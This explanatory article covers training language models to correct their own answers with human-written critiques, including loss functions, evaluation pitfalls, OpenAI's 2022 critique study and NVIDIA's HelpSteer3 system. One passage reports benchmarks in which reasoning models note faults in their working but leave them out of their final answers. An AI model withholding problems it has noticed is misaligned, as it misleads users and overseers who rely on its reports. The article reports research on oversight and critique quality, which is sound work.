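# Training language models to correct themselves with human-written feedback, and what the annotation costs

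## What is training on reference feedback, and how can one tell that it taught self-correction?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities it computes from the preceding text. In self-correction, the model revises an answer it has already produced, at the time of use. Some systems do this from instructions alone, while others are trained to do it. For this training, people criticise a model's answers and write better versions, and developers then fine-tune a model to imitate both the criticisms and the improved answers. Careful criticism takes time and money, so it matters how many examples a model needs and whether a cheaper source of criticism would work as well.

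### Initial response, feedback, refinement

In a widely cited definition, the critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-correction as using a language model to refine a model's responses at the time of use, with or without outside help such as a web search. This excludes training that only improves first answers, because the model never revises anything. It also excludes sampling ten answers and keeping the most common one, although that method is a difficult competitor for self-correction.

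The usual system has three stages, which are generation, feedback and refinement. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news report about a factory fire, and the model's initial response says that two workers died. The feedback stage takes the report and the summary and produces a criticism saying that both workers survived and that the summary omits the cause of the fire. The refinement stage takes all three texts and produces a new summary. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, write this scheme as three functions. A language model maps an input to an output, a critic model maps both to feedback, and a refine model maps all three to a new output. The feedback may be a score or prose. Scores are convenient for training, but a score of 4 out of 10 doesn't show which facts in the summary are wrong.

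Some systems skip the feedback stage and go straight from the initial response to a revision, which the survey calls direct refinement. In same-model correction, one model performs every step, while in cross-model correction a different model generates the feedback or the revision. Often a small fine-tuned model critiques the output of a large commercial one. Cross-model correction can be useful in practice, but it makes it harder to tell whether a model can correct *itself*, since a critic with information the first model lacks is a form of outside help.

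### The two training losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of an already fluent model on target texts that someone supplies. For each text, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and the program adjusts the model's weights in small steps to raise it. In practice, it minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, called the loss. A target token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

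For self-correction, each training example has four parts: the input x, an initial response y₀, a piece of reference feedback f*, and a reference refinement y*. The star marks a text that the model has to learn to reproduce. Two losses follow:

feedback loss = −log p(f* | x, y₀)

refinement loss = −log p(y* | x, y₀, f*)

The vertical bar means "given". Minimising the first loss makes the model more likely to write the reference feedback given the input and the initial response. Minimising the second makes it more likely to write the reference refinement given those and the feedback. Kamoi and colleagues describe this as the common approach. One network can learn to write both feedback and refinements, and most systems that use the same model throughout also train it on good first answers. In the expensive version of the method, people write the reference feedback. In cheaper versions, a stronger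 model writes it, or researchers build examples around synthetic wrong answers. Direct refinement needs only one loss, −log p(y* | x, y₀).

Neither formula contains a term for whether the revision improves on the initial response. The feedback loss measures how closely the model matches what one annotator happened to write. If the annotator complained about the missing cause of the fire and the model puts its probability on a complaint about the death toll, the loss goes up, even though the death toll was the worse mistake.

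The refinement loss has a less obvious problem, which is that the refinement model receives f* in training but not in use. With no human to write f*, it receives the feedback model's output, which may be vague, wrong, or aimed at a flaw that does not exist. This difference between the texts a model trains on and the texts it meets in use is called distribution mismatch. A refinement model trained only on sound criticism has had no chance to learn that criticism can be mistaken, and it may well follow bad advice as readily as good. A low refinement loss on new examples therefore shows only that the model can use good human feedback. Testing whether it can manage without that feedback requires running the whole chain on the model's own output.

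### Why instructions alone did not seem enough

A cheaper alternative is to prompt a model to review its answer, list the problems and try again, and early papers reported large gains from doing so. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of those gains to the use of correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one unaided round lowered the same model's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell after one unaided round, from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K and from 82.0% to 79.5% on CommonSenseQA.

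The 2024 survey reached a more general version of this result. Setting aside studies that used an answer key or started from needlessly poor first answers, it found no convincing success from prompting alone on general tasks. It allowed exceptions for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. The survey also found that models revise well when they receive reliable feedback but fail at writing it. Training on reference feedback addresses this weakness by giving models good examples of criticism. The survey did find that fine-tuning enabled self-correction, mostly with very large training sets, and it noted that small ones were unexplored.

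*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) partly changes the verdict on prompting. Many of the newer models it tested improved when asked to revise their work without outside help. The gains were largest on SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and where a candidate answer is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on that task. On the open-answer part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, but Haiku gained only about three points there and lost half a point on the multiple-choice part.

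Other recent results are less encouraging. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and found that automatic revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found average gains on several hard tests, but reasoning models, which already have extra training in multi-step working, benefited little, and correction took them a lot of time. Prompting now helps some models on some tasks. The gains are still clearest where answers are easy to check, and these are roughly the exceptions the survey identified.

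*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether capable models miss mistakes because the mistakes are in their own output. It planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own half-finished reply. Across 14 open models, the rate of successful correction was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared as the model's own. Tsui then looked at the data used to fine-tune ordinary chat models and found almost no examples of a writer changing course. The median number of words like "Wait" or "However" in an example was zero. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction shrank the gap by 76.0%.

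This supports the idea that training data can switch on self-correction. But adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, shrank the gap by 89.3%. Much of what the training supplied was therefore a habit rather than a skill. Planted errors are also an easy test. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them back to the models as a user's, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The experiment cannot show whether the rest were beyond the models' knowledge or were flaws that a model could learn to see from good criticism.

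### A fair starting point

It is hard to show that training worked, because a revision can look good just because the first answer was bad. In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask for *best-possible initial responses*, meaning that the model that answers first should have every resource that the later stages have, including tools, background knowledge and fine-tuning. A comparison is unfair if it withholds any of these resources from the first answer, although it can still show that the final output beats some other method. They reject comparisons that rely on information no real user would have, such as the answer key, as unrealistic for any purpose.

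Huang and colleagues give an example of how much this matters. An earlier paper had asked a model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 44.0% to 67.0%. But the instruction to use *all* of them was clear only in the feedback prompt. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, the initial responses included 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered the share to 75.1%.

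A reference refinement y* is also a good answer to x, so a fair comparison must use the refinements to train the model that answers first as well. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain from self-correction comes from having seen good answers. The survey criticises some trained systems for fine-tuning the correcting model more strongly than the model that produced the initial responses. Its checklist requires researchers to report how many annotations and how much computation a trained system used, and recommends evaluating the feedback directly, for instance by how often it detects a real error.

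A first answer can also score poorly because the grading program could not read it. Automatic graders extract a final answer from free text, and they mark a response wrong if it runs out of room before stating one. Revision gives the model a second chance to state it. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated accuracy changes where both answers were readable from those where readability itself had shifted. In the 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, formatting had a larger effect than changed content. Forcing a readable answer out of reasoning the models had already written closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect on content alone.

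Most of these models were small, and none had training in self-correction, but the warning also applies to models that do, because fine-tuning readily teaches a model to put its answer where the grader checks for it. The same problem may affect the benchmark by Tie and colleagues. On GPQA, a hard science test, their models averaged 18.6% at first and 40.7% with one prompted revision method. GPQA questions normally have four options, so the starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing, and some of the gain may have little to do with finding mistakes.

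### The same amount of computation

Self-correction takes at least one extra pass through the model, and usually several. Extra passes help even without any criticism. The simplest way to use them is self-consistency, which means sampling several independent answers and keeping the most common one. To be worth doing, self-correction has to beat self-consistency with the same amount of inference compute, not just improve on the first answer.

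Having models critique and revise answers often does not beat taking a majority vote over independent answers. Huang and colleagues found that a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made the comparison more exact by counting every token that each method generated, including critiques. In one method, Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer for three rounds, making seven calls in all. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 88.7% on GSM8K, against 92.3% for voting with the same number of generated tokens, and 66.7% against 73.0% on a set of competition problems. None of the seven methods tested reliably beat voting in any setting.

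In five of Mirzaei's six settings, the score after three rounds of Self-Refine equals that of a single plain answer, which is more damning than the averages.

These models were small (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), had no training as critics, and were tested on mathematics with 150 questions per test. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) provides counterexamples. It reports correction methods that consistently match or beat majority voting on OpenAI's o3-mini. On small models, one of these methods beats voting by more than 20 points on Game of 24, a number puzzle whose answers are trivial to verify. Stav and colleagues report no voting baseline for their gains, so it is unclear whether sampling another answer would have worked as well as revising the first.

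Majority voting also needs answers that a program can match and count, which rules out summaries and essays. For those, the natural comparison is best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the one rated highest by a reward model, a model trained to score answers. A critic trained on human feedback should arguably also be compared with systems built from the same number of annotation hours, spent on writing reference answers or labelling data for a reward model instead of writing criticisms.

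### Answers kept and answers fixed

A single accuracy figure hides two quite different events. Revision can repair a wrong answer, and it can ruin a right one. Where answers are simply right or wrong, accuracy after revision splits exactly. If a₁ is the accuracy of the initial responses, then

accuracy after revision = a₁ × (share of right answers kept) + (1 − a₁) × (share of wrong answers fixed)

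Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly at first. If it keeps 95% of its right answers when revising and fixes 20% of its wrong ones, its accuracy rises by five points, to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65. If it is just as good at fixing mistakes but keeps only 85% of its right answers, its accuracy falls by one point, to 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.59.

A more accurate model can tolerate less of this damage because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. If the starting accuracy is 90% and the first pair of rates stays the same (95% kept, 20% fixed), accuracy falls to 87.5%, a loss of 2.5 points. To break even, this model would have to keep almost 98% of its right answers. Zhang gives the same identity as a net change and uses it to explain why a small rate of harm can cancel out a much higher rate of repair in strong models.

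Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, introduced this split between right answers kept and wrong answers fixed, and measured both shares. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B kept 91.7% of its right answers and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had few wrong answers to fix and fixed only 23.9% of them. Most of the models they tested were far better at keeping right answers than at fixing wrong ones. Some barely revised their answers, such as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which kept 95.9% and fixed 5.6%.

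A model can also improve overall while changing many correct answers to wrong ones. In the figures from Stav and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but it kept only about 37% of the answers it had right at first. That looks more like guessing again than careful checking.

Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones tend to trade off. Yang and colleagues took Llama-3-8B and changed only the instruction for the second pass, averaging over three tests. When they asked the question again, the model kept 90.9% of its right answers and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones. An instruction that stressed confidence moved these figures to 96.2% and 14.6%, and one that urged criticism moved them to 67.8% and 48.7%. Putting more worked examples of standing firm in the prompt also made the model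 stand firm, on wrong answers as well as right ones. Zhang's later comparison of five instructions on BoolQ fits this pattern. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful demands to switch answers added more errors than corrections.

Prompts, then, mostly set how willing a model is to change its mind. If training teaches self-correction, it ought to do something prompts do not, and raise one share without paying for it in the other. Yang and colleagues tried this with a form of direct refinement, so no written feedback was involved. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to produce the right answer after seeing the question and an earlier attempt, and they varied whether the earlier attempts were right, wrong or a mixture. The results on BoolQ, in per cent:

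| Training data | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after revision | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only (plain SFT) | 63.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 42.8 |
| Earlier attempt always right | 53.8 | 53.8 | 99.1 | 1.0 |
| Earlier attempt always wrong | 58.8 | 41.5 | 1.3 | 98.9 |
| Mixture of right and wrong attempts | 62.4 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 57.8 |

The BoolQ numbers are unusually easy to interpret because each question has only two possible answers. If a model flips its answers at random, regardless of whether they were right, the share of right answers it keeps and the share of wrong answers it fixes will add up to 100%. The totals for the two one-sided models are almost exactly that, at 100.1 and 100.2. One learned never to change its answer and the other learned always to change it, and neither learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. The second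 model's fixed rate of 98.9% would look excellent on its own. Plain SFT reaches a total of 118.6 and the mixture 141.5, so the mixture did teach some judgement.

The fair-start rule reduces the gain slightly on BoolQ and more on GSM8K. On BoolQ, the mixture's revised answers beat its own first answers by 11.6 points, but they beat the best available first answers, those from plain SFT, by 10.4. On GSM8K, the mixture improved from 36.0% to 44.2%, a gain of 8.2 points, but plain SFT scored 39.3% on the first try, so the gain under the rule is 4.9 points. Yang and colleagues compared their method only with plain SFT, so it is unclear how it would compare with majority voting.

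If human feedback covers only flawed answers, it resembles the third row of the table and risks producing a model that finds fault with everything. Annotators therefore also need to see good answers and to write, in effect, that nothing needs changing. Yang and colleagues varied the proportion of BoolQ training examples that started from a right answer, and accuracy after revision was highest when that proportion was about 40%.

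## What did the first large study of human-written critiques find?

The method behind those two losses had its first large test at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of critiques, revisions and judgements from paid labellers. Their main aim was scalable oversight, which means helping people check work that is hard to check, rather than self-correction. But they trained a single network to answer, criticise and revise, and Kamoi and colleagues cite the study as their example of supervised fine-tuning on human-annotated feedback.

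### Six tasks and a story about Minecraft

The models worked on topic-based summarisation, which means summarising what a text says about one topic. Labellers read short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and wrote questions about them with answers of up to a paragraph. OpenAI asked for topics that a keyword search would not answer, and for at least one topic per text that the text doesn't cover, where the right answer is empty.

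In one of the paper's examples, the narrator describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself. The last line thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The question asks for a summary of the story's setting. Each model trained on six tasks, which look like this for the Minecraft story:

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Text and question | An answer | A medieval kingdom with a good and active king |
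| Critiqueability | Text, question, answer | Whether the answer has any flaw | Yes |
| Critique | Text, question, answer | A description of one flaw | The answer should mention that this is a video game |
| Helpfulness | All of these and a critique | Whether the critique is valid and useful | Yes |
| Conditional refinement | All of these and a critique | A new answer that addresses the critique | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |
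| Direct refinement | Text, question, answer | A better answer, with no critique to go on | The same new answer |

Critique corresponds to the feedback loss, and conditional refinement corresponds to the refinement loss. Critiqueability and helpfulness are yes-or-no questions, and the team scored each as the model's probability of "yes" divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no".

The revised Minecraft summary fixes only what the labeller criticized. It still has two sentences about the king's character and the narrator's curiosity, which are not part of the setting. Another labeller might have criticized those sentences instead.

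### How the team collected and used the human text

OpenAI collected the data in rounds because labellers needed a trained model's answers to critique. After each round, the team trained a model on all the data collected so far. The first round produced questions and answers. In the second, labellers rated the new model's answers from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques, each naming one specific flaw, starting with the worst. Any rating below 7 required a critique, and an answer with no critique counted as flawless. Labellers often rewrote the answer to fit each critique, building on the previous rewrite. In the third round, they judged critiques that a newly trained model had written.

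During fine-tuning, the model received the whole sequence of text, question, answer and critique, but the training program masked everything except the words a person had written for the current task and computed the loss only on those. Without the mask, training the model to critique a flawed answer would also have made it more likely to produce that answer.

Training one network on all the tasks was also deliberate, because it meant that the critic had no training the answerer lacked. This only partly provided the fair start that Kamoi and colleagues later asked for, because the training recipe lists the human rewrites as targets for refinement but not as first answers.

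Labellers wrote each critique and its rewrite together, so every conditional refinement example had a human critique in its input. About half of the examples started from a model's answer, and the rest from an earlier rewrite written at least partly by a human. This created a distribution mismatch, because in use the model had to revise its own answer using its own critique.

### Were the critiques any good?

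Labellers judged the fine-tuned model's critiques helpful more often than those of prompted models in the style of InstructGPT, then OpenAI's general instruction-following model. They judged human critiques helpful much more often than either. The prompted models still did surprisingly well for models with no training on the task. The comparison covered only answers in which a person had found a flaw. This probably favours the human critics, because it leaves out answers whose flaws only a model had spotted.

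Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though there was less in those answers to criticise. The share of answers in which labellers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the best. Saunders and colleagues also built four synthetic tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program can check every answer and critique. The trend on these tasks was similar but less consistent, and they saw no strong reason to treat it as a general law.

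Later studies have not upheld the ranking of human critiques over model critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that, for code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred critiques from a model further trained with reinforcement learning to human ones in 63% of cases. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), model judges preferred frontier models' critiques of photographs to human ones in most pairs, though the judges may simply favor prose written by models.

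Critics that write well can still overlook a lot. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed only by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their verdicts depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favored specific detail and conventional practice, even when that detail contained the flaw.

### Revising with a critique and without one

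Saunders and colleagues then had models revise their own summaries and measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the revision beat the original. A model could decline to revise, because the original stayed if it had the better critiqueability score. Large models improved their summaries with or without a critique. Small models gained little or nothing, and without the option to decline, they did exceptionally badly at revising from critiques.

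With a single critique, revision had no clear advantage over direct refinement. It did better only when the model wrote several critiques and revised using the one with the highest helpfulness score, which is best-of-N applied to critiques. More candidates seemed to help, although the results were noisy. In the commentary *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team considered a win rate of about 60% suggestive but too small to be decisive evidence of critique quality. The commentary's sample revision also shows that the trade-off between length and detail is unclear. The critique was that a summary of a cricket tournament should name the winner, and the revision is the old summary plus one sentence.

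Writing eight critiques takes roughly as much computation as writing eight new answers. When the team wrote eight new answers instead and kept the one with the best critiqueability score, the result was about as good as using the critiques. Writing eight direct refinements of the same answer and keeping the best looked better still, and may have beaten the critiques.

The version that beat direct refinement included critique text in the refinement prompt, but only after a scorer trained on human yes-or-no judgements had discarded the weaker critiques. Without the scorer, the advantage disappeared. When a similar scorer chose among direct refinements, the results were as good or better with no critique text. On this evidence, the human judgements of quality improved revision more than the human-written critiques did.

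Another possible explanation is that the refinement model had trained only on human critiques, which were better than the average model critique. Picking the best of eight may just have restored the kind of input it was trained on, in which case the critique's text did matter. Giving the refinement model human critiques at test time would help to separate the two explanations. Direct refinement was trained on the same human rewrites with the critiques deleted, so the comparison tests whether a critique has to be present when the model revises. It doesn't test whether asking labellers to write critiques was worthwhile, because having to name a flaw may have improved their rewrites.

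Mirzaei provides later evidence that training matters for a scorer. Untrained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters sampled eight answers to each maths problem and selected one as the best. They scored 5 to 17 points lower than voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Other researchers had found that a trained verifier beats voting at about that size, so Mirzaei concludes that training makes a verifier worthwhile.

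Newer models do benefit from an unselected critique. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, prompting two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on planning, news summaries, logic puzzles, code optimisation and story writing. Revising with a single critique from the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, beat direct revision by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the task. The critic's size made little difference. Hand-graded samples from the logic puzzles help to explain why, since 64% of the smallest critic's comments were free of misleading advice, compared with 70% for a critic about fifty times larger, whose main advantage was catching more errors.

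The size of the model doing the revising mattered far more. When the first answer and critique came from the 32-billion-parameter model, revisions were worse than the first answer in 12 of 30 combinations of task and refinement model. Yang, Harris and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the smallest refinement model had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, and the model had damaged parts that were already right. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the largest model ignored. This agrees with the 2022 finding on small models. The experiment did not include a comparison with sampling several direct revisions and keeping the best, which was the hardest baseline to beat in 2022, so the case for the critique is still incomplete.

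### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this by putting three abilities on a common scale:

- **Generator:** the quality of an ordinary answer.
- **Discriminator:** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's critiqueability score.
- **Critic:** the quality of the better of two answers when the model writes a critique of each, a person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder critique wins.

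The differences between these are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. The generator's win rate is 50% by definition. A perfect chooser would reach 75% against an answer drawn at random from the same pair. Half the time the random draw is the chosen answer, a tie that counts as half a win, and the other half the chosen answer wins, so the win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

On summaries, the discriminator did better than the critic, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Showing people eight critiques per answer instead of one helped the critic, but it still seemed to do worse than the discriminator. In a related test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. The helpfulness score of its best critique separated them less well than the critiqueability score did, however many critiques it wrote.

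Among the synthetic tasks, the discriminator was better on logical formulas, while the critic was better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The critic had an unfair advantage there, because a program that is always right removed its false critiques, so it could guess at flaws and have only the correct guesses count. The gap may have narrowed with scale for most of these tasks, but it widened for reading comprehension.

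Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator could recognise a labeller's writing style and learn that this person's summaries tend to attract complaints, without detecting any particular flaw. Some of the gap may therefore not reflect flaws that the models found but did not report.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, make the gap easier to inspect. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave such models faulty questions without warning, such as an anatomy question with a geometric diagram attached. On average, five models noted the fault in their working 47% of the time but mentioned it in the final response only 28% of the time. The average model left out 46% of the faults it had noted, with rates ranging from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for ByteDance's Doubao. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests requests for recommendations that rest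 on false premises, seven models left out 27% of the faults they had noted. These flaws were in the user's question rather than the model's own answer, but the models had already put them into words, so they failed to report the flaws rather than to find a way to express them.

Models can also correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues planted arithmetic mistakes in the working of DeepSeek-R1 models. On 55% to 78% of grade-school maths problems, the final answer was right although the working was still wrong. The models corrected the mistake in their working on under 6%, while a small Qwen3 model did so in 42.7% of cases. Planted errors were again easier to correct than natural ones. When the 8-billion-parameter R1 model worked undisturbed, its working reached a wrong result on 17.5% of the problems,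 and its final answer corrected only about one in nine of these.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compares models' ability to criticise answers with their ability to answer questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts as a critic matched those of a far stronger model 95.3% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the share of errors it detected, because high agreement is easier to reach when most answers deserve the same verdict.

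### What the labellers missed

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the critiques helped people by asking labellers to write down every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight model critiques that they could adopt or edit. The texts were longer than those in the training data. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. The people who planted the flaws then checked what the other labellers had found.

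| | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the planters judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary, as judged by the planters | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labellers with help found more of the planted flaws, and the share of valid critiques barely fell. This is evidence that they didn't simply accept whatever the model suggested, though the first two rows alone could also mean that they did, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Most of the additional flaws they found were minor, but they also found more major and critical ones. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

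Carelessness doesn't fully explain why annotators miss errors. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, yet they caught far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did with only a prompt. The same study found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated flawless. Quality control doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 research-paper annotations that had passed quality control and found 26% of them wrong, often because annotators had overlooked fine details.

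Unaided human feedback is therefore incomplete. The critiques that labellers write are mostly sound, but the absence of a critique is weak evidence that an answer is good. In the 2022 data, an answer counted as "flawless" if the labeller wrote no critique. By that rule, labellers working alone would have marked 46% of the model summaries in the experiment as flawless, and labellers with help only 22%. If the additional critiques are valid, about half of the "flawless" labels from labellers working alone would be wrong. The error rate in the training data may be lower because its texts were shorter.

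The labels on supposedly flawless summaries are therefore the least reliable, and these are the examples that should teach a model when to leave an answer alone. A model that points out a real flaw the labeller missed gets a higher loss in training and a lower score in any test that uses the same labels. But imitation does not limit a model to what one labeller would notice, since the critic that helped these labellers had learned from the same pool of people.

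Giving labellers model critiques is the obvious remedy, and OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting work to do this when labelling training data. However, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested model suggestions on 410 annotators doing subjective labelling tasks and found that the suggestions pulled their labels towards the model's own without making them faster. When the researchers used those labels to grade models, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

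## Does human-written feedback still help stronger models on open-ended tasks?

OpenAI's 2022 study covered one kind of summary, and written critiques beat direct refinement only after a scorer had removed the weaker ones. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested human feedback on stronger models and on almost any kind of chatbot request. NVIDIA, their employer, paid people to critique 81,642 responses to real users' prompts and to edit 14,461 responses. The prompts cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Many have no single right answer, so majority voting doesn't apply.

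The system uses one model to write the initial response, a feedback model to criticise it, and an edit model (NVIDIA's name for a refinement model) to rewrite it. Wang and colleagues built the feedback and edit models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

### Four rounds of training

The first round was SFT on the feedback. Each piece of feedback opens with a fixed sentence that rates the response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, and explains the rating in two to ten sentences. The model learned to reproduce this feedback from the conversation and the response, using the feedback loss described earlier. The team made one pass over the data and kept the version that did best on a validation test. This was the version from about three quarters of the way through, so the last quarter of the human feedback brought no measurable benefit.

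The second round was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the edits. The edit model received the conversation, the original response and feedback from up to three people, and learned to reproduce the human edit. The team presented the feedback in every possible order so that the model would not give more weight to whichever piece came first.

The third round produced a reward model for edits. In one of the paper's examples, a user types only "Tourism marriage" and gets a long list of facts about destination weddings. An annotator complains that the bullet point on "unique experiences" is too generic to need its own entry. The good edit deletes that bullet point and changes nothing else. The bad edit also deletes it, but then drops a point about the local economy and adds a paragraph on legal paperwork, neither of which the feedback mentioned. For 3,274 responses, the team had a good edit to set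 against two kinds of failure, which were edits that followed the editor's own opinion and plain copies of the original. The reward model gives each edit a score r, and training minimises

reward loss = −log σ(r_good − r_bad), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss shrinks as the good edit's score rises above the bad one's.

The last round was RL and took only 47 steps. For each prompt, the edit model wrote four edits and the reward model scored them. The training program compared each score with the average of the other three, then made edits that beat that average more likely and those below it less likely. If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first edit gets 2 − 2/3, or about +1.3, and the last gets 0 − 4/3, or about −1.3. A small penalty kept the model from drifting far from its SFT version.

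At inference time, the feedback model samples ten pieces of feedback. The system discards any that describe the response as perfectly helpful and passes up to three of the others, chosen at random, to the edit model.

### Why imitation taught the editor to copy

After SFT alone, the edit model returned around 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear problems. The human edits included no unchanged responses, so the model did not learn this from them.

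Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the loss, which is summed over individual tokens. Suppose a human edit has 400 tokens and 380 of them match the original. A model that copies the original then predicts 95% of the tokens correctly, so it can get a low loss while learning little about the 20 tokens the human changed.

The model always chose the most probable next token, which probably made this worse. If an annotator has a 2% chance of starting an edit at each of 50 places in a text, the probability that they change something is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Even a model that has learned these odds perfectly gives copying a 98% probability at each place, so it copies at all 50 and makes no edits.

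After RL, the model no longer returned unchanged copies. RL avoids the problem because the reward model scores a whole edit rather than single tokens, and it had learned to score an unchanged copy below a good edit.

This fix doesn't teach the edit model that leaving a response alone can be right. Annotators edited only responses with something to fix, so the reward model's data always ranks an unchanged copy below the edited version. The models in the BoolQ experiment described earlier needed examples of right answers to learn when to keep them, and the edit model had no comparable examples. The rest of the system doesn't teach it to leave responses alone either. Even if every piece of feedback calls the response perfect, the edit model still runs, with the word "None" in place of the feedback.

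### What each part added

Wang and colleagues used three benchmarks. Arena Hard has 500 difficult prompts from real users, more than half of them about programming. A GPT-4 model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4, and the score is a win rate. AlpacaEval has 805 mostly simple prompts and a similar judge, and its scores are corrected for the judge's preference for long responses. MT Bench has 80 two-part questions of medium difficulty, graded from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so its scores may be slightly inflated.

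The researchers tested the system on Llama 3.3 70B and Nemotron 70B. Nemotron is NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of the older Llama 3.1 70B, and at the time it was the strongest open model of that size on these benchmarks.

| System | Arena Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 62.4 (59.9–64.9) | 35.0 | 8.29 |
| With trained feedback and edit models | 74.8 (73.1–77.2) | 36.9 | 9.07 |
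| Nemotron 70B alone | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 | 8.98 |
| With trained feedback and edit models | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 | 9.16 |
| Same, but no RL for the edit model | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 | 9.12 |
| Trained feedback, Nemotron prompted to edit | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 | 8.94 |
| Nemotron prompted for both | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 | 9.11 |
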